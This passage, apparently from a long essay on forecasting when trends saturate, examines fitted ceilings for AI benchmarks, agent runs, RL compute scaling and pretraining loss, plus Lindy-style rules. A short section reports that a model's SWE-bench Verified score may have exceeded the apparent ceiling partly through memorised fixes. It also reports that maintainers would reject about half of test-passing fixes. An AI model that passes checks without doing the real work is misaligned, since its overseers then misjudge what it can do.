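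A forecaster allows for a lower ceiling, K, by replacing p / (1 - p) with p / (K - p). The next table repeats the Tier 4 forecast with different ceilings for the old problems. The target in each case is 97.6 per cent of what a model could attain.

| Assumed ceiling on the old problems | Reason for choosing it | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | no errors | July 2027 |
| 92% | earlier estimates of the error rate | June 2027 |
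| 67% | notice of May 2026 | January 2027 |
| 62% | final count of June 2026 | December 2026 |

Using the lowest ceiling removes about two thirds of the error in the date. It gives a forecast of 93 per cent for September 2026, or 38 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set. GPT-6 Astra solved 40, so the forecast was wrong by only two problems but still wrong by three months. Close to the ceiling, a single problem changes the log-odds so much that going from two unsolved problems to one takes almost three months on the original line.

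The 62 per cent figure is rough because a model can sometimes get credit for a faulty problem, but the errors clearly lowered scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly similar.

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it can be to work out a ceiling from an audit. It consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests check whether a model has fixed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, which suggests a ceiling of about 84 per cent.

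The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark seemed close to its ceiling. Yet Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9 per cent, according to *AI R&D Automation*, an online summary of research trends. It must have passed about 50 of the problems with faulty tests. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which may explain the result. A model that has memorised the original fix can pass a test that would reject an equally good alternative. If that happened here, the score exceeded the apparent ceiling partly through memorisation, and it overstates how well the model can repair unfamiliar software.

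Forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores have been wrong in both directions. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the best actual score as 74.5 per cent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 88 per cent for the end of the year from a survey of 421 people. Some expected scores to climb the steep part of the S-curve and then level off at around 90 per cent.

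A straight line fitted to the log-odds of the score would have forecast too slow a rise. The score rose from 71.7 per cent at the end of 2024 to 80.9 per cent a year later. If its log-odds had kept rising at that rate, the score would have reached 93.9 per cent in mid-2028, about two years later than it actually did.

Epoch had doubted that faulty problems were holding scores at about 80 per cent, partly because models had between them solved 87 per cent of the problems. This combined share is a useful check on a proposed ceiling, because a better model could in principle solve at least that many. However, it gives only a minimum for the ceiling, and problems that models have memorised can inflate it.

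### The dispute over RE-Bench

Some benchmarks have no obvious maximum. In METR's RE-Bench, models try to improve machine-learning code as much as they can. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, but a model can score above 1.

In *Timelines Forecast*, the model published with AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used RE-Bench to estimate when AI would reach an early step towards outperforming the best programmers. The top score at the time was about 0.6. They defined saturation as 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, and fitted a logistic curve whose ceiling they drew from a normal distribution centred on 2.0 (standard deviation 0.25). The curve reached 1.5 in 2026. They said the choice of ceiling made little difference, because changing it by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year.

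In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal objected that AI 2027 used a guess for the most important number, the ceiling of the logistic curve for RE-Bench scores. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit put scores already close to their maximum. titotal didn't believe that result and offered it as evidence that nobody can find the ceiling of a logistic curve from data that stop before the inflection point.

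titotal argued that the saturation date had seemed insensitive to the ceiling only because all the ceilings Lifland and Jurkovic tried were well above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, scores would never reach saturation. titotal also found that the simulation used date ranges entered by the forecasters instead of the fitted curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

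In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters defended their guess, which they had based on METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores and on the scores people had already reached. They thought it good practice to combine a statistical fit with judgement. They also defended departing from the fitted date, which Lifland thought had too little uncertainty. They added the words "within this range" to their original sensitivity claim. They basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, said they had been short of time, and left it out of their next model.

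Later results support parts of both positions. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had raised the score to 1.13 by the end of 2025, so the ceiling titotal got from the free fit was far too low, and the forecasters' judgement was better than the data alone. But the new score still wasn't enough to determine when models would reach 1.5. The next table is based on a line from 0.6 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, using p / (K - p) with several ceilings.

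| Ceiling | Basis | Date of reaching 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Lifland and Jurkovic's central guess | October 2026 |
| 1.82 | average of the maximum scores for all seven tasks, from Epoch AI | November 2026 |
| 1.67 | average of METR's estimated ceilings, from Lifland and Jurkovic | February 2027 |
| 1.55 | illustration | August 2027 |
| 1.4 | titotal's example | never |

The forecast dates are close together when the ceiling is far above the target, and they spread out quickly as the ceiling gets closer to it. Lifland and Jurkovic's claim was therefore true of the ceilings they tested, but their write-up included an average ceiling estimate of 1.67, which is below the range titotal says they tested.

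The Metaculus question *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) shows a median date of 31 March 2027 from 13 forecasters. In newer results, Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 97 per cent, up from 62 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. These results don't show whether either model has reached 1.5, because they count each attempt only as a success or a failure, and a model could pass every task without averaging 1.5.

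### Full benchmarks and continuing progress

A score can level off while the ability behind it keeps growing at the same pace. Suppose a model of ability a solves a problem of difficulty d with log-odds a - d. If ability rises by the same amount every year, so do the log-odds, but the score flattens as it nears 100 per cent. Its inflection point comes when the model's ability equals the problem's difficulty. The person who wrote the problem chose that difficulty, so the inflection point doesn't show that AI progress has begun to slow. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, and if the difficulties are unevenly spread, the log-odds of the overall score can also rise unevenly.

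Harder tests can help distinguish a saturated benchmark from a stalled capability. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, even though SWE-bench Verified had little room left by then. A combined index can keep rising only while it includes some tests that models still fail, so its makers have to keep adding them.

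FrontierMath's history shows how quickly people can run out of hard tests. A mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4 recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the first three tiers seemed safe for years to come, and that machines were expected to score no more than 5 per cent. Within months they scored 10 to 25 per cent, and the organisers added Tier 4. *AI co-mathematician* quotes a description of Tier 4 that said some problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades". GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100 per cent on the corrected Tier 4 set when Epoch evaluated it in September 2026, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4*, LLM Reference's compilation of benchmark results.

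A claim about a limit also has to specify which models it covers. In October 2025, Epoch AI wrote in a thread reposted on Lightnews that GPT-5 "caps out below 50%" on FrontierMath, even if run infinitely many times. All the models Epoch AI had tried had together solved 57 per cent of the problems.

Epoch may well be right that GPT-5 would solve only about half of Tiers 1 to 3 even with unlimited attempts, since extra attempts bring fewer and fewer new solutions. But that limit did not apply to later models. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half in a single run, if we combine Epoch's figures of 52 per cent for problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent for the rest.

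Errors in the benchmark may explain part of the apparent limit. The audit later found errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems. The remaining 58 per cent is almost the same as the 57 per cent that models had solved by October, though this could be a coincidence, because some of the solved problems may have been among the faulty ones. Still, anyone who took the 57 per cent as a limit on AI's mathematical ability would have been counting many problems that no model could have been expected to get right.

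A high score can also overstate what a model can do. In a METR study cited in a comment on AI Futures Project's blog, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench Verified fixes that passed the automatic tests. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose tasks give clear feedback and rarely involve several projects at once, unlike real AI research. Models can therefore reach a benchmark's ceiling well before they can do the work it is supposed to represent, and keep improving at that work after the benchmark can no longer measure it.

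## S-curves fitted to controlled AI training and agent runs

Benchmark records come from whichever models companies release. In a controlled study, researchers take one model, keep the conditions fixed and record its score as they give it more time or computing power. They choose how far to extend each run, repeat runs to measure the noise and average over many tasks to reduce it. They can also fit a curve to the first part of a run, then continue the run to check the forecast. Two large studies have made accurate forecasts this way, but in both, the early data already extended past the midpoint of the curve.

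### Twelve hours of work by AI agents

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou et al., 2026), a ByteDance study, gave five AI models 134 long tasks in software engineering, science, mathematics and other fields. Each model worked as an agent, running programs, submitting its work for scoring and revising it after feedback. It made three 12-hour attempts at each task. The researchers tracked the best score so far, on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged it over all the tasks.

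They fitted a log-sigmoid, which is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time:

S(t) = K / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

K is the ceiling, tmid is the time at which the score reaches half of K, and β sets the curve's steepness. The curve matched all five records closely, with an r² of at least 0.997. When fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it forecast the remaining hours with a typical error below one point for every model.

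The next table shows the scores with the midpoints and ceilings from the fits to all 12 hours.

| Model | Score at 6 hours | Score at 12 hours | Midpoint (hours) | Ceiling | Share of ceiling at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 0.8 | 55 | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 0.9 | 60 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 1.2 | 52 | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 4.8 | 63 | 59% |
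| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.0 | 31.0 | 0.9 | 34 | 91% |

The first 6.5 hours of data extended past the midpoint for every model, to more than five times the midpoint for four of them and about a third beyond it for GLM-5.1. So the forecasts don't show that a fit can work before the inflection point.

These midpoints are inflection points only on a logarithmic time scale. On a linear scale, a log-sigmoid with β of 1 or less slows down from the start. The published scores imply a β between about 0.4 and 1, so the agents gained fewer points with each successive hour, and these runs had no accelerating phase that could have misled a forecaster.

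The forecast was also fairly easy, because scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. A rule with no ceiling does almost as well. It adds points for each doubling of time at the rate observed between hours 4 and 6, and its forecasts for hour 12 are off by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The test is good evidence that the curve can predict the next few hours, but weak evidence that its ceiling is right.

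Averaging over many tasks made the curves smooth. On a single task, an agent might make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly. Zhu and colleagues found that the fitting error fell steadily as they averaged over more tasks. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) used EdgeBench's public scores to forecast individual tasks. In 53 of 252 cases, no log-sigmoid with the slope typical of that kind of task could reproduce the growth between hours 2 and 4.

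*Avalon-M1* (2026) fitted the same formula to 784 new runs on EdgeBench tasks. A single agent reached half its ceiling after 0.30 hours, and teams of agents, which first had to recruit members and plan, took 0.34 to 0.38 hours. Nearly all of a 12-hour run again came after the curve's midpoint.

### Four curves with different ceilings

Zhu and colleagues compared the log-sigmoid with three other S-curves: the log-probit, the log-Gompertz and the Weibull. The log-probit is a cumulative normal curve in the logarithm of time, and the log-Gompertz is a Gompertz curve in the same variable. The Weibull curve gives the chance of success by a given time. All four had nearly equal errors, from 0.390 to 0.404 points. A straight line in the logarithm of time had an error of 0.717 points, so the slowdown was real.

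The next table also compares the ceilings, using the published scores. Each ceiling comes from the curve that passes exactly through a model's scores at 2, 6 and 12 hours.

| Curve | Error in EdgeBench's fits (points) | Ceiling for Claude Opus 4.8 | Ceiling for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 | 55 | 71 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 | 54 | 74 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 | 56 | 109 |
| Weibull | 0.404 | 53 | 55 |

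All of these curves pass within half a point of the scores at 4, 8 and 10 hours. For Claude Opus 4.8, which had nearly levelled off, their ceilings differ by at most three points. For GLM-5.1, the highest ceiling is about twice the lowest and exceeds the maximum possible score of 100. If the GLM-5.1 curves continued to 72 hours, they would still be within 1.5 points of one another, so even a run six times as long might not show which ceiling was right.

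GLM-5.1's fitted ceiling is also sensitive to noise. A log-sigmoid through its scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours has a ceiling of 66. If the 8-hour score were one point lower, the ceiling would be 41, and if it were one point higher, the curve would have no finite ceiling. Lowering Claude Opus 4.8's 8-hour score by one point gives a ceiling of 51, and raising it by one point gives 60. The researchers' fits used many more readings, which reduces this sensitivity, but readings from the same runs share much of their noise.

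Zhu and colleagues accept that they cannot choose a curve by quality of fit alone. They prefer the log-sigmoid because they theorize that solving some parts of a task helps an agent solve the rest. The rate of progress is then proportional to the share already solved multiplied by the share still unsolved, as in the logistic equation. They also say that harder parts take multiplicatively longer to find, which would explain the logarithmic time scale. The theory is plausible, but it assumes that solved parts help about equally everywhere and that tasks have similar midpoints and speeds. Zhu and colleagues say the curve can fail if a task has bottlenecks.

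They also warn that the fitted ceiling may not be permanent, because longer work could open up approaches that an agent cannot use in 12 hours. The ceiling also applies to only one model. On 18 of the tasks, the number of points gained in the first two hours rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex (released September 2025) to GPT-5.5 (released April 2026). An agent levelling off during a run is therefore no evidence that AI progress is levelling off from one model to the next.

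*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) objects that EdgeBench gives no reference for judging how much an agent has saturated. It proposes Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. If one set of independent attempts is ten times as large as another, its best attempt should beat the other set's best ten times out of eleven, which is a 400-point lead. Repeated independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and an agent that gains less is using the extra power less effectively than repeated attempts would.

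A flattening score could reflect the scoring scale as much as the agent. EdgeBench compares continuous work with independent attempts, though only on 17 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts.

### Reinforcement learning with more compute

Training can be tested in the same way. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured how reinforcement learning results depend on computing power, or compute. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at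 each.

They fitted a sigmoid to the pass rate R as a function of compute C:

R = R0 + (K - R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, K the ceiling, Cmid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness. In the longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger model, the first 16,000 GPU-hours were enough to predict the result at 45,000.

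By then, however, most of the improvement had happened. The curve fitted to the longest run had its midpoint at 10,909 GPU-hours, and on that curve the model had made 93 per cent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent by 100,000. The forecast covered a rise of at most three percentage points in the pass rate. For the larger model, the early data covered about 90 per cent of the gain.

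Khatri and colleagues repeated one kind of run three times to estimate the error in the fitted ceiling. The ceilings varied by at most 0.015, and the researchers suggested an error margin of 0.02. This margin covers differences between runs but not error from fitting the wrong form of curve.

The choice of curve mattered much more. For the longest run, the sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645 whether the fit started at 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours. A power law, in which the distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to a power of compute, gave 1.0 when the fit started at 1,500 GPU-hours and 0.74 when it started at 5,000. Khatri and colleagues could reject 1.0 because they continued the run and saw the pass rate level off near 0.65, an option that forecasters of oil or population did not have.

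The search also considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80. This probably did not affect the longest run, whose ceiling was well inside that range, but it could hide how uncertain the ceiling was for a shorter run, as a narrow prior can.

The forecasts also require training to remain stable. The first method Khatri and colleagues tried broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a widely used alternative broke down after about 6,000. A curve fitted before the breakdown has no term that could predict it. Khatri and colleagues designed their final method partly to avoid such failures, so its good record does not apply to less stable methods.

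Changing the method could also raise the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and the larger model had a ceiling of 0.71. As with oil, a curve fitted to data from one technology could not have predicted the effect of the next.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the approach on other models and compared the sigmoid with a log-linear law, in which each doubling of compute raises performance by the same amount, without a ceiling. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but those for coding and planning were more variable. Any plateau appeared only late in training. They also show that both laws can approximate the same learning process over a limited range, which helps explain why early results may not show whether growth has a ceiling.

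### The floor under pretraining loss

Before reinforcement learning, companies pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text, called a token, in a huge collection of writing. The loss measures how poor the predictions are. A standard scaling law gives it as

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The loss curve has no inflection point, because the loss falls more and more slowly from the start. But estimating its floor is much like estimating the ceiling of an S-curve, because researchers have to infer it from models whose loss is still well above it.

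Suppose that three training runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have losses of 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19. If the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same proportion each time, the floor is 1.70 and the gap shrinks by 30 per cent per step. The estimated floor would rise to 1.90 if the last loss were 1 per cent higher, and fall to 1.38 if it were 1 per cent lower. Real studies use many more runs and measure loss more precisely, but they also have to estimate five numbers instead of three.

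The best-known version is the Chinchilla scaling law (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022). *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots, refitted the formula, and found that the original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit. Confidence intervals as narrow as those published would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500.

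A later check supports this criticism. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 points from a published figure and estimated the exponent that determines how to split extra compute between a larger model and more data. Its interval for the exponent was about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the original width of about 0.001. The central estimate was still about 0.50, which supports the original advice to increase model size and data together, but does not show that the floor was equally well estimated.

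The fitting procedure may explain the false precision. Researchers can calculate an interval by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data. The 2026 check reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the original solution, which makes the program less likely to find different ones. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the safer standard procedure for a single fit, which starts from every point on a grid and keeps the best result. For the Chinchilla formula, the grid has 4,500 starting points, and the initial values for the floor range from about 0.37 to 2.7.

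### What people mean by saturating scaling

A claim that scaling is saturating could mean that loss is close to its floor, that each doubling of compute yields less improvement, or that companies are increasing compute more slowly. These claims are easy to confuse because each can make progress look slower.

In the example with three runs, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.30, the second by 0.21, and a third would lower it by about 0.15. The formula gives diminishing returns from the start, even while the loss is far above its floor, so they are not evidence that the floor is near.

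A company moves along the same curve faster when its compute grows faster. If compute grew tenfold every year, the gap to the floor in this example would shrink by 30 per cent a year. If compute grew about threefold, the gap would shrink by about 16 per cent a year. Yearly progress would roughly halve, even though a given increase in compute would still bring the same return.

A fitted curve can accurately measure the return on extra compute within the range researchers have tested, and somewhat beyond it if conditions stay the same. It can also estimate the floor, but much less certainly. It cannot show whether companies will keep increasing compute, which depends on things like money, chips and electricity.

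In November 2024, several news reports suggested that pretraining was running into limits. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. These claims were mainly about the return on pretraining, and they rested on accounts from people in the industry rather than on published fits of loss against compute.

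METR's time horizons kept growing quickly over the following year, so anyone who took the reports as a forecast of a general plateau in AI progress was wrong.

That growth doesn't show that the reports were wrong about pretraining, because companies were expanding reinforcement learning at the same time. Khatri and colleagues report that compute for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, which left plenty of room to expand. A curve fitted to pretraining results alone could not have included the gains from reinforcement learning, even if its estimate of the floor was exactly right.

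A direct test of the reports would compare the loss of the largest new models with the loss predicted from smaller runs, using the same text. If the losses matched, pretraining would still be following its scaling law, and any disappointment would have to come from the diminishing returns already in the formula or from a weaker link between loss and useful ability. If the losses were higher than predicted, the law would have failed at that scale. Time horizons and benchmark scores cannot distinguish these cases, because they combine the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and the time a model spends on each task.

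## Ways to forecast saturation with less error

Researchers in the controlled studies could check a forecast by continuing the run, but a forecaster who has only the early part of a curve needs other information. Sandberg and colleagues first suggest not forecasting from S-curve fits at all. They admit that this may be too strict, since businesses and governments have to act on weak evidence, and they mainly advise learning as much as possible about the process behind the curve.

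### A ceiling from outside the data

If the ceiling comes from another source, forecasters need the early data only for the growth rate and the date of the inflection, which those data determine much better than the ceiling. Hubbert took his total for American oil from geologists. In an epidemic, forecasters can estimate the ceiling from R0. In the SIR model, an R0 of 1.5 means that 58 per cent of the population is eventually infected, and an R0 of 3 means that 94 per cent is. That range is far narrower than the range of ceilings that would fit early case counts. But R0 is also very uncertain when a disease is new, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, and both percentages assume that people don't change their behaviour.

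Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, forecast the number of privately owned battery-electric cars in Germany with a Bayesian version of the Bass curve. They could not get a satisfactory estimate of the ceiling, probably because adoption was at an early stage, so they fixed it at 41 million cars, assuming that most private cars will eventually be electric.

The priors for the rates of independent buying (p) and imitation (q) came from earlier products. One version used products of many kinds, and another used a smaller set specific to electric cars. The two versions gave different forecasts at first, but similar ones once the model was fitted to five and a half years of registrations. A nonlinear least squares fit, without priors, did worse. Its intervals were far too narrow because it ignored the uncertainty in p and q, and they moved drastically as new data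 arrived.

Forecasts up to 2040 also changed little when Maier and Scherer assumed ceilings other than 41 million. This is useful to an insurer planning for 2040, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is 41 million. Their model puts the peak in new adoptions at about 2056, and the ceiling has little effect on the curve that long before the peak. Their intervals also leave out uncertainty about the ceiling.

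A forecaster with no good outside estimate of the saturation level can show a curve for each of several assumed levels. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) has four curves for four assumed market sizes instead of one curve with a fitted ceiling. Readers can see how much the forecast depends on the assumed market size, but not which of the four sizes is most likely.

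### A known growth rate

A forecaster who knows the growth rate, r, cannot mistake the effect of a ceiling for a slightly lower r. For the three early readings used before (t = -4, -3 and -2, with K = 100 and 5 per cent noise), knowing r raises the lower end of the interval for K from about 22 to about 44. The interval still has no upper end, and would have one only if the noise were below about 4 per cent.

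The known rate, r, also has to be very accurate. Even with error-free readings, fixing r 5 per cent too high lowers the estimated ceiling from 100 to about 57, and fixing it 5 per cent too low raises the ceiling to more than 600.

Forecasters rarely know a growth rate that well. Maier and Scherer's prior, based on earlier products, puts the middle two-thirds of the probability for q between about 12 and 46 per cent a year. In Sandberg and colleagues' 500 simulated trials, even knowing r exactly did not make individual estimates of the ceiling more accurate.

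### Pooling similar cases

A hierarchical model fits many similar cases at once and assumes that their parameters vary around shared averages. Its estimate for each case falls between that case's own fit and the group average. If ceilings differ between cases with a standard deviation of 30 per cent, and one case's own fit has a standard error of 60 per cent, the best weight for that fit is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²), or 20 per cent. The group average gets the other 80 per cent.

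Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020), in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, pooled cumulative case counts from 40 countries up to 14 May 2020. They held back the last 2 to 28 days of data and forecast them. At every forecast length, pooling gave smaller squared errors than fitting each country separately, and its advantage tended to grow as the forecasts got longer. Adding 45 facts about each country, such as population density and smoking rates, made little difference.

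This is good evidence for pooling in forecasts up to four weeks ahead, although squared errors in raw case counts mostly reflect the largest epidemics. It doesn't test the predicted final totals, and the one for the United States was far too low. Lee and colleagues predicted a total of 1,760,569 cases there when the count was already 1,417,774, and they expected the curve to reach 99 per cent of that total by 16 July. The count later reached tens of millions, and Sandberg and colleagues cite the paper among those whose forecasts were too optimistic.

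Pooling reduces errors that are independent from one case to the next, but not an error that all the cases share. The countries whose curves had already flattened, such as China, had been through one wave and had imposed strict controls. Using their data extended that pattern to the other countries' forecasts. The estimated totals also ranged from under 10,000 cases to 1.76 million, so the group average was a poor estimate of any one country's total. Pooling data from earlier products carries a similar risk, because long sales records tend to exist only for the successful ones.

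### Several curves and several weightings

*Beyond S-curves* (2022) warns that forecasts are significantly less accurate when the assumed growth model is wrong. Early data rarely show which model is wrong, so a forecaster can fit several families of curves and report the spread of saturation levels they predict.

The Richards curve that Lee and colleagues used covers a range of curve families with a shape parameter, which is 1 for a logistic curve and approaches 0 for a Gompertz curve. If growth is fastest when the total reaches 1,000 units, the limit is about 2,700 for a shape near 0, 2,000 for a shape of 1 and 1,600 for a shape of 3. Lee and colleagues note that the shape is hard to estimate. They gave it a prior with a median of 1, so the logistic curve remained the starting assumption.

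A forecaster who fits several curves should report the range of their ceilings, not just the average. If one of the curves has no finite ceiling, the ceilings have no finite average, and leaving that curve out makes the others look more certain than they are. Even the full range covers only the formulas the forecaster tried, and none of the usual S-curves allows for a second wave of infections or a new way to extract oil.

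Fitted ceilings tend to be too low, so Modis refits the curve with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent readings the most weight. He adds that the forecaster must do this "within reason".

Modis's practice can correct a modest bias once the data constrain the ceiling, but it can't supply a ceiling when they don't. Suppose a forecaster has four early readings from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, at t = -5, -4, -3 and -2, and the reading at t = -3 is 5 per cent too high. A fit to the last three readings gives a ceiling of 38, and a fit to the first three gives no finite ceiling. Keeping the highest result would mean forecasting growth without end, and any lower figure would come from the forecaster's judgement.

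### An early ceiling as a lower bound

Sandberg and colleagues use the same bias more cautiously, treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound. They also treat the fitted inflection date as a lower bound, but find this less useful because the forecaster learns only that growth may not have peaked yet.

They expect the rule to hold when damping grows at least in proportion to the level. If damping grows fast as soon as the level rises above zero, they would treat the fitted ceiling as an upper bound. They give no worked example, and Richards' model implies the opposite when the data are good enough to show the slowdown.

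Suppose the true ceiling is 100, and a forecaster measures the proportional growth rate exactly at levels of 10 and 30. A logistic fit in effect draws a straight line through those two growth rates and puts the ceiling where the line reaches zero. If damping is strong from the start and then builds slowly (an exponent b of 1/2), the fitted ceiling is 69. If damping starts late and then rises steeply (b = 2), it is about 260. On this calculation, the fitted ceiling is an upper bound when damping starts late and rises steeply.

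With noisier data, the fitted ceiling tends to be about twice the current level regardless of damping, so it is a lower bound while the process is below half its true ceiling. Treating the fitted ceiling as a lower bound is therefore reasonable for most early fits, but risky where growth could continue without slowing until it reaches a fixed limit, such as a legal quota.

### Assuming a trend will last as long again

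In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander suggests that people who have no model of the process should, by default, expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. His median forecast is therefore another seven years, with a 22 per cent chance that the trend ends within two years.

The 22 per cent follows if the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. For the trend to end within two years, its total life must be less than nine years, so more than 7/9 of it must already have passed. The chance of that is 1 - 7/9, or 22 per cent. In general, the chance that the trend lasts more than x further years is

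7 / (7 + x)

This equals one half when x is 7, so the median is seven years. Alexander also says the trend should continue for seven years "on average", but the mean remaining time is infinite because the chance of a very long future shrinks so slowly.

The forecast depends on whether the rule sets the mean or the median remaining life equal to the present age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), on how long signals from alien technology might last, uses the mean. Under that definition, the chance of lasting x more years is the square of the fraction above, so the AI trend would have a 40 per cent chance of ending within two years and a median remaining life of 2.9 years.

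The physicist J. Richard Gott popularised the median version in 1993. Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that its usual derivation fails. Half of all trends in progress are in the first half of their lives, but that fraction does not give the probability for a particular trend once its age is known. The forecast also depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand about how long such trends last. Gott's rule follows only if the prior probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T², which means that no particular timescale stands out.

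In 1999, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and students. Six were over ten years old, and for each of these he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age. The rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long. Gott declined, and by mid-2008 all six had died. People know roughly how long dogs live, so they should use that knowledge instead of the rule.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives the rule a better foundation. A long past can suggest a long future even if the risk of ending is constant, as long as that risk is unknown, because surviving for years is evidence that the risk is low. If every level of risk seems equally likely beforehand, the result is exactly 7 / (7 + x). But Ord also reports that studies have confirmed the effect for some categories of things and not for others, and nobody has shown that AI trends are in the first group.

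It is also difficult to choose when the trend began. Alexander calls 2019 somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017 as an alternative. He also says that the start should be the last time the trend changed shape. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, which arguably counts as a change in shape.

| Assumed start | Age in 2026 (years) | Chance of ending within two years | Median end date |
|---|---|---|---|
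| 2017 | 9 | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% | 2028 |

Even with the start date settled, Gott's rule gives little guidance, because its 95 per cent interval for the remaining time of a seven-year-old trend runs from about two months to 273 years. The rule also estimates when the trend will end but not the level it will reach. Seven more years would multiply METR's time horizon by about 4,000 if it doubled every seven months, and by about two million if it doubled every four.

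The rule is useful mainly as a check on unsupported claims that a trend is about to end. Alexander himself thinks understanding the process is better. In his example, a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of one kind of jet engine before the airspeed record stopped rising.

### Deriving a slowdown from its causes

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) start from a possible cause of slower AI progress: companies may not be able to keep increasing computing power so quickly. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and new ideas may become harder to find.

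From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and the compute used for research and training both grew at roughly constant rates. Under these assumptions, growth in the horizon must then be proportional to growth in compute:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute grew half as fast, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

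Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. Compute on that path grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The model forecasts a 50 per cent time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. A one-month horizon at 80 per cent reliability comes seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them falls after the slowdown. The model has no ceiling, so the horizon keeps growing exponentially at the slower rate.

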